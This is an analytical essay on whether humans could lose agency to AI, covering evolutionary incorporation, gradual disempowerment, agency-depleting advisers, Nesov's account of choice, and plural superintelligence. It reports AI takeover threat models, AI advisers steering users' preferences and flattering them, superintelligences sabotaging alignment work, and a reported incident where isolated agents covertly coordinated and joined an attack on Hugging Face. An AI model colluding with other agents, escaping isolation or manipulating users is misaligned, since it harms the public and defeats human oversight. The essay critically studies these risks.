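AI systems might instead form their own lineages by copying themselves with variations, and then become tied to people as two species do in a symbiosis. Researchers have studied self-copying programs for decades and, more recently, autonomous agents built on language models. Rainey gives no example of an AI lineage that evolves in step with a human one. He expects that such lineages' interests could diverge from people's, so the partnership would need ways to police cheating or choose better partners.

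Rainey's clearest candidate is AI that children inherit from their parents, which would not require an implant. *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model*, a study of microbes, notes that partners can become a new unit of selection without one living inside the other, if they are inherited together more often than expected by chance. Parents already pass on phones, apps and settings, but no stable rule gives every child an AI system derived from their parents' system. Companies also replace their AI models within months or a few years, while a human generation takes decades. A child's system would therefore probably resemble its maker's latest product more than anything her parents had used, unless their data and settings came with it.

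Human–AI composites vary today because people use different systems in different ways. They also have a little heredity, since families hand down devices and data. But they do not reproduce as composites, so by the biological test no human–AI individual exists.

Businesses might become such systems faster than families. Firms vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if a firm's routines, training and decision rules were all in software that its owners could copy. A hospital group, for example, could then install its system in a new building and recruit doctors to fit it. If the new hospital resembled the old one, and the groups that copied themselves most reliably became more common, selection would be acting on hospitals and their AI together. Rainey expects such organisations to keep people to the extent that those people comply with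 the AI's routines. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, draws from Rainey and Hochberg the similar idea that competition between whole cultures could become a faster competition between combinations of culture and AI.

A system can make people its working parts without passing this test. Armies use soldiers as parts even though armies don't have offspring. But passing the test would make incorporation harder to stop. Nobody would have to plan or want incorporation, because hospitals whose doctors fitted the system would go on producing more hospitals like themselves.

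### The complex cell as a precedent

The cells of animals, plants and fungi descend from a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. In Rainey's account, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. It lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey and Hochberg use this history to suggest that people could become parts of an entity that AI coordinates, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

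*Endosymbiotic interactions in the fungal kingdom* reviews research on microbes that live inside fungi. This research suggests that a loose association can develop into metabolic dependence, then gene loss, and finally genetic integration with the host. People and AI have the loose association and some dependence, since some offices and hospitals would struggle if their software stopped. But biological dependence is more severe. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that units that fully depend on each other typically can't exist apart. Humanity, by contrast, lived without AI until very recently. Nothing in the human case yet matches gene loss or genetic integration.

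Rainey's main lesson is a sound warning that people may not stay in control of AI just because they invented it. Selection on the composite would favour whatever arrangement helped it to reproduce, and control would tend to go to the part best placed to coordinate information, development and reproduction. People could be essential to the whole and still subordinate, as mitochondria are in cells.

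The comparison is much weaker as a forecast. Richards, Eme, Archibald and their co-workers (2024) call the origin of complex cells one of the most difficult problems in biology, so the precedent is only partly understood. The losses also differ in kind. A mitochondrion can't easily regain genes that its ancestors lost, but if a doctor forgets how to read scans, her daughter can still learn, provided that somebody is left to teach her. People, unlike microbes, can also see what is happening to them and change the rules. According to the German science news service idw, Rainey and Hochberg think the outcome depends less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship.

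A superintelligence might not follow this pattern at all, because it might well design replacements for its human parts, which the nucleus never did for the mitochondrion. People would then remain parts of the system only until their replacements were ready.

### Why some people would welcome it

Some researchers see a global brain as a goal. Francis Heylighen became director of the Global Brain Institute when it was founded in 2012, according to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019). In *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society*, Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017) describe the network of people and technology as a nervous system for a planetary "social superorganism". They hope it will be more intelligent than today's society and help make that society sustainable. They also want it to empower diversity, so its members would not have to become alike. Schneider,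 who is more worried than they are, agrees that a global brain could warn of natural disasters and biological threats and inform climate research.

Much ordinary experience supports their hope. A violinist in an orchestra gives up the freedom to play whatever she likes whenever she likes, and in return takes part in a symphony she could never perform alone. Languages and legal systems also restrict people, but let them do far more than a hermit can. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that groups of humans, together with their cultures, have formed a kind of early organism for more than half a million years. If they are right, people have long been parts of higher-level individuals and have still made plenty of choices. However, no member of those groups could outthink all the others combined, as a superintelligence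 might.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks the new mind would be valuable in itself. Schneider quotes his excitement about the coming birth of "a global Web mind", of which today's internet is only an early form. She replies that earlier enthusiasts didn't anticipate misaligned AI, cyberattacks or social media bubbles.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to upload their brains and join the greater intelligence, which would be closer to merger than to incorporation. A person who did this successfully would gain the larger mind's powers instead of serving it from outside. Schneider doubts that it would work, because a program that copied all of a brain's connections might not preserve the person's consciousness or identity. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, from 2023, calls Kurzweil's dates for the turning point obsolete.

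Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, asks what would make an AI a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future. He expects AI and the merging of people with machines to expand life far beyond humanity. If the amount of valuable life in the future matters most, it might be worth giving up human control to get enough of it. But someone would first have to establish that the successor had whatever makes a life valuable. Schneider was a guest on the series, and the description of The Trajectory's *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not* mentions that a fluent chatbot can talk convincingly about consciousness without being conscious, which is one reason this would be hard to establish.

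People who fear incorporation can accept that the whole would be more capable and still ask who would benefit. When cells form a body, they lose freedom and the body gains efficiency. Selection on human–AI composites would favour people's welfare only where it helped the composites to spread. Schneider worries about governments that see everything their citizens do and about personalised chatbots that learn and exploit each user's weaknesses, and a system of that kind could run very efficiently while making the people in it miserable.

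The violinist auditioned for her place, can hear what the orchestra is playing, and can resign. A person inside a megasystem that even specialists can't identify has none of these protections. The diversity Heylighen hopes for would require institutions that provide them, above all a practical way to leave, because an organisation that can lose its members has some reason to treat them well. Mitochondria can't leave their cells, because they have lost most of the genes their ancestors used to live alone.

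## The view that people would hand over their choices step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies step by step, as firms, governments and individuals each replace human work with AI because the AI does the job better. They say this could happen without any machine seeking power or anyone intending the result, and that the loss could become permanent and might end in human extinction. A peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML the same year. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view rather than reporting a finding.

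### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people make them do so, by voting, choosing what to buy and deciding what to read, and partly because they have needed people. A factory owner needs workers who are healthy and willing enough to turn up. A government that wants taxes and soldiers can't let too many citizens strike, flee or revolt. Cultures need living members to pass them on, and the Shakers, who forbade sex, have almost died out.

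Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this second support. Once machines are better than people as workers, advisers, artists and even companions, institutions can thrive without looking after people. The deliberate controls would weaken too, because a consumer with no income can't choose what to buy and a voter can't judge a policy she can't understand.

Some oil states offer a partial precedent. Their governments are funded by oil revenue, so they need little from their citizens and often neglect them. Norway also became rich from oil but treats its citizens well. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions that are strong beforehand can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades.

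### One turn of the loop

Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would be hard to stop because a loss in one domain speeds up losses in the others.

The country's insurers replace their claims staff with AI, and any insurer that refuses loses customers to cheaper rivals. Wages fall as a share of national income while AI companies' profits rise. The government now gets more of its revenue from a few companies than from millions of workers, and a strike by the remaining clerks would not halt claims processing. When the companies ask the government to drop the rule that a person must approve every rejected claim, ministers have good reason to agree.

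The companies also spend some of their profits on shaping public opinion. AI systems produce most of the country's news and entertainment, and many people talk to an AI companion every evening. People start to find it odd that a tired official should decide anything important. Voters therefore accept that insurance claims no longer need human approval, and later accept the same for hospital treatment and parole. That opens more jobs to AI, and the cycle repeats with fewer workers who could strike and fewer voters who would object.

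The loop can start elsewhere. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts it in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), elections still take place, but the winners approve recommendations from AI systems whose workings nobody can follow.

Nobody has observed the full loop. The economic step is the easiest to believe, since firms do replace workers when it saves money. The cultural step has less support. *Memetic Capture* claims that social media has already proven it by shifting elections, but the only work it cites for this is from 2014, and researchers still dispute how large such effects are. The loop could also work in people's favor, since those with money and votes could use each to protect the other. It works against them only if AI's competitive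 advantage is stronger than their efforts to resist.

### Twelve sensible decisions

This example of a grocery wholesaler uses invented figures to show how people can lose the ability to take back decisions they have handed to AI. The firm makes a profit of £100,000 a year. Its staff make twelve kinds of decision, such as what to order, what to charge and which lorry goes where. Every few months the manager hands one kind to an AI system, and each handover saves £20,000 a year. Rival wholesalers do the same, and competition passes the savings on to shoppers, so the firm's profit stays at £100,000.

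After five rounds, the manager could still put people back in charge of everything. Her costs would rise by £100,000 and the firm would break even. After six, going back would lose the firm £20,000 a year, but she has no reason to notice the difference, because the sixth handover saves exactly as much as the fifth. After twelve, going back would lose the firm £140,000 a year, and it would soon close.

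Parliament could still require all wholesalers to return to human buyers at once, so that no firm would lose out to a rival. Food would cost a little more, and the shelves would empty, because training a buyer takes years and the people who could have taught the job have left. The work has also changed, since the AI now places thousands of small orders an hour with suppliers whose own systems are built to handle them. No minister dares to require the switch. The handovers each made sense for the manager who made them, but neither the managers nor Parliament can now reverse them.

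*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that once AI sets the pace, firms need more AI just to keep up. It compares this dependence to our dependence on the power grid, but governments still decide who runs the grid and what it may charge. Similarly, Parliament could no longer do without the wholesalers' AI, but it might still order the AI to buy from local farms, and so keep some of the influence that Sienicki and Sienicki set out to measure.

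### When AI does what people want

Intent alignment, the goal of much safety research, means that an AI system tries to do what its users or makers want. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this is not enough to protect human agency, because people's wants partly depend on the advice they get. A system that seeks people's approval can satisfy their existing wants or lead them to want things that are easier to provide. Mitelut and colleagues expect powerful systems to drift towards the second, because predictable people are easier to please. This can happen without the system lying or seeking power, and its users may not notice because people can still feel in control after they have lost it.

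Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. A person needs several valuable goals to choose from and the means to achieve the one she chooses. The definition therefore concerns what she will be able to do later, and a free choice today can reduce her agency. In symbols, a person's agency at time *t* is

*F*ₜ = Σ *f*(*g*ᵢ,ₜ),

where each *g*ᵢ is a goal open to her and *f* is its worth to her long-term well-being, allowing for her ability to achieve it.

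Adding up the values of a person's options can hide the loss of one of them. Suppose a young woman could become a nurse or a carpenter, each worth 5, and an AI system's advice raises nursing to 12 but puts carpentry out of reach, reducing its value to 0. Her total rises from 10 to 12 although she has lost one of her two options. Mitelut and colleagues try to prevent this by multiplying the new value of any goal that has shrunk by a penalty factor. As written, their formula fails here because 0 times any penalty is still 0. They would need to penalise the size of the drop instead.

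They propose that an AI system should maximise expected human approval plus this measure of agency, across everyone its action affects. They admit that a full calculation may be impossible and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a workable start.

They also ran three small simulations of a person who repeatedly picks one of four actions. In the first, the actions give 1, 4, 10 and 100 points, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth one point on average. The person picks at random 10,000 times while a simple learning program observes and estimates each action's value. Over ten runs, the program rated the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. It favored some actions over others even though the person had no preference, because its estimates of the riskier actions varied more.

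The second simulation has no AI, but the value of each action to the person drifts at random. She still picks all four about equally often. The third adds an adviser that recommends whichever action it thinks she values most, and each recommendation makes that action slightly more valuable to her. The push is only 1/200 as strong as the random drift, yet she ends up relying on a single action, because the pushes build on one another while the drift largely cancels out. An adviser that knows only her starting values also narrows her choices, but less. A fixed limit on the adviser's influence preserves her choices, a result that Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

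The third simulation shows that a weak, steady influence can outweigh a much stronger random one, but the programmers put the steady influence in by hand, so the result doesn't show that real advisers have one. The simulated person also has no second adviser or friends who disagree, and never gets bored. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) summarises the worry as users becoming "increasingly predictable and dependent", but the simulations model only predictability.

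The simulated person also may not be worse off. She earns far more reward with the adviser than without it. The adviser has served her well by the values she ends up with, so someone who thinks it has harmed her must explain why her earlier values, or the options she no longer wants, should count. One reason is that she would need the other actions if her circumstances changed and her one remaining action stopped earning reward.

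### Whether people would still own the machines

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) turns the economic part of the argument into a model. It defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people:

*P*ₕ = *w*ₕ*L*ₕ / (*w*ₕ*L*ₕ + *w*ₐ*L*ₐ),

where *w* is the wage, *L* the share of the work, and the subscripts h and a stand for humans and AI. Human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, so that *w*ₕ = *w*₀*e*^(−λ*L*ₐ), where *w*₀ is the starting wage and λ sets the speed of the fall. If λ is 2, a value chosen only for illustration, and AI does half the work, wages drop to 37% of their old level. People do half as much work at that wage, so their total earnings drop to 18%.

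This fall is an assumption of the model and isn't derived from data. The model also leaves out income from property, so a retired billionaire has no economic power by its measure.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson bases his objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mainly on property. If machines do all the work, their earnings will go to their owners, who will be people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among cheaply copied workers might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to collect in a few human hands. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is ten times more likely than all humans losing power even though researchers have solved technical alignment. This is his rough view after a couple of days with the paper.

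Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that an owner may have little say over what she owns on paper. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no control over it. But English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that people would lose power without noticing.

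Someone who owns no shares has lost her influence whether a few hundred people control the machines or nobody does. The difference matters more for her chances of getting it back, since she could hope to persuade, tax or overthrow human owners.

### Whether handing over is a loss

Delegation often widens choice. A refugee with a translation app can talk to a doctor, a landlord and an employer. Her agency has grown by Mitelut and colleagues' own definition, because she can now reach more of her goals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots, also doesn't treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself.

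Davidson goes further, arguing that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He suggests that leaving big decisions to humans might come to look like leaving them to a ten-year-old. The comparison leaves out that parents expect a ten-year-old to take over one day and give her practice, while a society that has handed over its decisions gets less practice every year. Mitelut and colleagues also ask who would have the right to hand over control on everyone's behalf, and whether doing so would remain safe as the AI kept changing.

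The refugee's app serves her own goals, and she can delete it and find an interpreter. The wholesaler's manager had the same freedom for five rounds. Delegation that people can end gives them the benefits Davidson describes at little risk to their agency, but he would also accept handing over choices in cases where they can't end it. The outcome in those cases depends entirely on the AI being aligned and staying aligned.

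### Whether people could stop it

If people lose control gradually, they have time to respond. Davidson expects them to understand the problem much better once it has begun, and to have powerful AI to help them with it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, although layoffs can also lead to strikes, new political parties and bans.

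Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could cause upheaval in the same way, long before the technology justified it. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". His historical cases are analogies, as he acknowledges, and conflict over AI may not restore human control. A country could fight bitterly over AI and still give it control of the army, perhaps because of the fighting. But he is right that forecasts should account for resistance, which has accompanied most large changes in how people work.

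Kulveit and colleagues answer that defending human influence in one domain shifts the burden to another. If people live on state payments because they no longer earn wages, they depend more on the state's goodwill than before, just as the state comes to need theirs less. The researchers propose ways to measure and strengthen human influence and to limit AI's, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

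Much turns on whether competition forces everyone to hand over. Suppose two rival countries each gain 3 a year if both keep people in charge, and 1 if neither does. A country that hands over alone gets 5, and the other gets 0. In any single year, handing over pays better whatever the rival does. If the two expect to face each other indefinitely, and each would answer a handover with a permanent one of its own, restraint pays when

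3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ ½,

where δ is the weight a country gives to next year compared with this year. Two governments that care about the future could therefore hold back.

Davidson thinks the real contest resembles this repeated game, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and honest AI advisers could help them reach an agreement. But the game stops repeating if one year's lead makes the rival's response harmless. Restraint is also harder among many players who can't watch each other, as with the wholesalers. And a president or chief executive may be less free than the game assumes, since an organisation can replace a leader who slows it down. This problem is related to Kulveit's work on agents nested inside larger agents.

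Davidson tried to build the best case for the other side. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. In this scenario, using slightly misaligned AI brings an advantage, so people adopt beliefs that excuse it, and those who refuse to use it control a shrinking share of the economy. He found this case more convincing than he had expected.

A comment in the online discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that "corrigible" AI, which people can correct and redirect, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would help where people can't redirect a system, but the wholesaler's manager can't afford to stop hers, even though it would obey her if she told it to stop.

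### Whether it needs a superintelligence

The wholesaler's AI only has to be somewhat cheaper than her staff. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path for whole economies, in which widespread use of capable AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic necessities, without any single system being responsible.

A superintelligence might end this process early. Davidson points out that gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI serves people somewhat badly for many years without trying to seize power. He doubts that this middle state would last if millions of superintelligent systems were working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. The systems would either want to help and mostly fix the problem, or they would sabotage the work, which would be a more familiar kind of takeover. He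 allows that the middle state might last, for instance if a society knew how to build truthful AI but preferred AI that flatters.

If he is right, gradual loss is mainly a danger of the years before superintelligence. But by the time a superintelligence arrived, people might already have given up most of their power to interfere with it.

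## The view that human agency would survive

A superintelligence that nobody could interfere with might still leave people's choices their own. Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI and decision theory, argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* that a system doesn't take away a person's choices just by foreseeing them or carrying them out. Other writers expect agency to survive for practical rather than philosophical reasons. Some think superintelligence will be a society of many people and machines, with no single system able to absorb the rest. Others think AI will remain a technology that people control.

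### Choices in a predictable world

Suppose the laws of physics and the state of the world a century ago together settled everything the hospital doctor will do today. Some philosophers conclude that she isn't free. Compatibilists disagree, because they think a choice is free if it comes from the person's own reasoning and desires in the right way, whatever caused those. The doctor weighs the danger of the anaesthetic against the danger of waiting, and orders drugs rather than the operation. She still makes the decision, because her reasoning is one of the physical events that lead to the order. If she had weighed the dangers differently, she would have ordered the operation.

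Nesov treats a superintelligence the same way. Suppose the system correctly predicts that the doctor will choose drugs, and gives them an hour before she decides. The decision can still be hers if the treatment depends on what she would decide. If she had been going to choose the operation, the system would have predicted that and booked the theatre instead. A system that was overriding her would have given the drugs either way.

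Nesov compares a person to a program and the world to the computer that runs it. A program that doubles a number and adds one turns 3 into 7 whether a phone, a supercomputer or a clerk with a pencil runs it. A machine that turns 3 into 8 is running a different program. The program therefore determines the answer, although the machine computes it. In an earlier essay, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, he adds the example of a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into faster instructions that behave the same way. Even if the programmer then deletes the original code, its meaning still determines what the machine does. He regards a brain as a clumsy simulator of a person, and thinks a superintelligence could be a better one.

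The comparison with physics is weak because a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, could adjust its behavior to get a particular decision out of the doctor. Let *f*(*m*) be what she does after reading a message *m*. She may be so contrary that *f*("you will operate") is drugs and *f*("you will order drugs") is the operation. No forecast that the system shows her can then be true, and Nesov takes this as a sign that it can predict her without deciding for her. But to get her to operate, the system only has to find some message for which *f*(*m*) is the operation, such as an alarming but true case report. One reader of the earlier essay pointed out that a person who puts a kettle on a gas stove controls whether the water boils without controlling any of the processes inside it.

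Nesov replies that manipulation this strong replaces the person. In his view, the doctor hasn't lost control of her decisions, because she is no longer there to make them. This makes his claim true partly by definition. A doctor steered by a well-chosen case report is still the same person, and she has good reason to complain. Another reader raised the case of a follower who repeats whatever a cult leader tells him. The follower chose to obey and could stop, so it is odd to say he is no longer there. Nesov needs a way to tell which influences replace a person and which don't.

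### Hypothetical histories

His answer starts from every possible story of the doctor's life, each in full detail. In one she reads a persuasive drug trial, in another she hears the patient talk about the granddaughter's wedding, and in a third a machine rewrites her brain. Her decision in each story depends on what happens to her in it, but the whole collection is the same whichever story comes true, just as the full table of a program's outputs is the same whichever input somebody types.

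Nesov then removes the stories in which the decisions aren't legitimately hers, such as the one where the machine rewrites her brain. Some of the stories he keeps contain no superintelligence or expert swindler. In others, her ability to think improves in mild and unintrusive ways. Her decisions in the remaining stories, taken together, are his standard for what she would legitimately choose.

Removing the illegitimate stories can reverse the result. Suppose that in 400 of 1,000 stories a machine rewrites or manipulates her, and she always orders the operation. In the other 600, which are legitimate, she orders drugs 480 times and the operation 120 times. She then favours the operation by 520 to 480 across all the stories, but favours drugs in four out of five legitimate ones. Whoever decides which stories to remove therefore has great influence over what counts as her choice.

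Nesov wants the doctor to settle most of this herself, through decisions she makes inside the stories. Let *L* be a set of stories, and let *E*(*L*) be the stories that the doctor, as she is in *L*, would accept as legitimate. He is looking for a set where *E*(*L*) = *L*, meaning that she would accept exactly the stories in it. There may be several such sets. In some stories she joins a strict religious order and comes to believe that life outside it corrupts her judgement, while in others she never joins and thinks the order manipulates people. The doctor in each set can accept that set's stories and reject the other's. If the superintelligence chooses between the sets, it regains much of the influence that Nesov meant to exclude.

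He leaves the details of the construction open. He mainly claims that it gives a firmer standard than whatever a person might ask for when facing a superintelligence directly. That is plausible for crude cases like brain rewriting, but ordinary help is harder to classify. One reader imagined a superintelligence that finds someone a spouse by making a driverless car bump her car at the right moment, and compared this to a friend who seats two single people together at dinner.

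Nesov also concludes that a superintelligence, however capable, can't make people's decisions for them. If it steers the doctor, the result isn't her decision. If it doesn't, it can learn what she would decide only by following her thinking, which is a way of consulting her.

### Whether a correct model has chosen for her

A system could consult the doctor, in Nesov's sense, by simulating her thinking without waking her, so his argument doesn't rule out substitution, though it does separate better substitutes from worse ones. Suppose one system orders drugs because 90% of doctors with her age and training would do so, and another because it has simulated her own reasoning about this patient. Both happen to be right tonight. But if the wedding would have changed her mind, only the second system would have caught that, and only if it also had the information the patient would have given her.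 A compatibilist can plausibly credit the second system's order to the doctor, whereas the first system only predicted her decision from what similar doctors do.

Agency includes doing the choosing, and the doctor asleep at home did none, even if the simulation of her was exact. If the simulation was detailed enough to deliberate as she does, then arguably a second doctor made the decision and the first found out when she woke up. She learned nothing from the case and can't tell the family how she weighed the risks. This matters to someone who values choice as part of living a life, but not to someone who values it only because it produces treatment that fits the doctor's judgement.

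A reader of the later essay objected that free will depends partly on skills, such as controlling short-term urges, and that people who defer to AI will let these skills decay. Nesov answered that he was addressing a different claim, that people would naturally become unnecessary for arranging their own influence. In at least some of the hypothetical histories, the doctor keeps practising, so her judgement does not decay.

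That reply separates the doctor in the histories from the doctor on the ward, who is out of practice. If the living doctor asks for an operation and the histories point to drugs, the system can refuse her request in the name of her own legitimate decision. To her, this looks just like being overridden. Nesov accepts an even wider separation, in which humanity might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination, although people there could decide to demand a more solid existence. He suspects this is "too unapologetically transhumanist for most readers".

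People could also keep this kind of agency with very little power. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov writes that a superintelligence could have non-coercion as one of its aims, and so let people who already exist keep some autonomy. They might then run their own lives in a small corner of a world it controls. His argument challenges the idea that a much greater intelligence would abolish human agency simply by existing, but it gives no reason to expect that the intelligence would aim at non-coercion.

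### Extrapolated wishes and a solved world

Yudkowsky proposed a related standard, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. A superintelligence following it would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that those wishes agreed. For example, if a patient demanded an operation because he had misread a leaflet, the system would act on what he would want after reading it properly.

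Nesov suspects that imposing such a result from outside would miss the point, because making decisions is close to what it means to define one's values. He would let people in the hypothetical histories improve their own judgement and keep deciding, instead of having a system calculate their final values and deliver the outcome. Both proposals face the problem of telling whether a person has been improved or replaced. The patient who has read the leaflet is clearly the same man, but a version of him who had thought about death for a thousand years might want things he would now find repellent. Extrapolated wishes may also fail to agree, and Nesov allows that even one person's possible lines of reflection might settle only into separate clusters.

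Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* raises a worry that applies even if everything goes well. In a "solved world", machines could do anything people do for a purpose, and do it better. Nobody would need a doctor's years of training, and she could treat patients only as a sort of hobby. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI*, a self-described quick post that puts great value on autonomy, argues that superintelligent agents would probably bring a kind of existential catastrophe even if they were aligned.

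In an earlier essay, mostly a reaction to Bostrom's interviews about the book, Nesov argues that nobody else can take over the task of making one's own decisions. This is more convincing for some decisions than for others. When a doctor looks for the drug least likely to damage a patient's kidneys, there is a correct answer, and a superintelligence could find it without the doctor. But whether to risk an operation or spend a year in bed depends on what the patient prefers. Nesov's argument therefore applies much better to the patient's choice than to the doctor's, and much of what people do at work resembles the doctor's. People whose lives are built around being useful would still have Bostrom's problem.

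### A society instead of a single mind

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences because they can do things no person can do alone. He sees AI as another way to map and extend human relationships. He thinks engineers who separate AI from people make it less useful and also dangerous, because it loses the feedback that keeps it stable. He points to Japanese factories after the Second World War, where workers got better at improving their own part of the production process when they were given well-chosen information about the whole.

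In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they think the picture of one enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. Earlier leaps, such as language and writing, also came from new ways for many minds to work together. People and AI would sometimes act together as "centaurs", and a person might join and leave several of these in a day. On this view, intelligence would grow as a city does, so there would be no single superintelligence to absorb human agency.

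Part of their evidence comes from inside AI models. They report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate as they work, in which different perspectives question and correct each other. Nobody trained the models to do this. The researchers then encouraged more of this debate and concluded that it makes the models more accurate on hard problems.

The finding supports the view that good reasoning benefits from disagreement. It is weak evidence against a single absorber, because the whole debate takes place within one system that one company can own. A government contains many people who disagree, yet it can still act as a singleton. People outside the system have most reason to care whether any of the voices inside can stop it on their behalf.

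Evans and colleagues admit that companies and states already act in ways "no individual member can fully control". They also describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, in a system functionally more intelligent than him. The scribe is a good example of incorporation, so a plural superintelligence could absorb people even if no single member of it did. A plural society also need not contain people. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter considers an intelligence explosion that ends in a society of machines, all trying to approach a mathematical ideal of the most intelligent agent.

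Weyl's use of the word also obscures a difference in scale. A company can build an airliner, which no employee could do alone, but its employees can still understand its plans, argue about them and quit. In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, the economist Jakub Growiec imagines a superintelligence that outthinks whole companies and societies, and could therefore take over every key decision about civilisation. Weyl's examples show that people can live with organisations more capable than themselves, but are weak evidence about a system that could outthink all those organisations together.

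Evans and colleagues propose keeping people in control through institutions in which AI systems and people check one another, as the branches of a government do. A labour ministry's AI could look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, and a court's AI could test whether the executive's risk assessments respect the constitution. People would hold some of the roles throughout. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show why such institutions would have to be designed with care. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Having many agents didn't prevent the attack, but they all came from OpenAI and were taking part in the same test, so they weren't the mixed institutions that Evans and colleagues have in mind.

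### AI as a technology under human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the world but stayed under human control. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, but think this threatens human control only if it gives AI power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings. They think people can prevent that. Much safety research tries to ensure that powerful systems have good aims, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop systems from gaining so much power.

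They suggest ordinary engineering methods, such as giving an AI system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit and making its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because she would either approve them without real scrutiny or lose out to a competitor who skips the check. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it.

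They also expect adoption to take decades. Factory owners needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A more recent example is a tool for detecting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in the tests were partly based on decisions doctors had already made.

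Narayanan presented newer evidence in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. His team compared models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful if it always handles the same 70% of tasks, but much less useful if any task might fail without warning. This helps explain why companies still need people, but it doesn't show that they always will, since reliability is improving too.

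Narayanan hopes that people using AI will stay ahead of AI acting alone. In one sense they can hardly fall behind, because a person can always take the machine's advice. But in chess, a player with a program can hardly do better than follow it, so she makes the decisions in name only, adding nothing and slowing the game down. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test. They object that persuading people to give a small sum to charity proves little, because people often do that willingly.

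Their confidence depends on such limits. A superintelligence as defined here would beat people at almost every kind of thinking, so it could exist only if most tasks turned out to be like chess. Narayanan sees creativity as a further barrier. He said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, though he allowed for a few possible counterexamples in narrow areas, such as the mathematical problems that Paul Erdős posed. He called his explanations for this gap hypotheses that still need testing.

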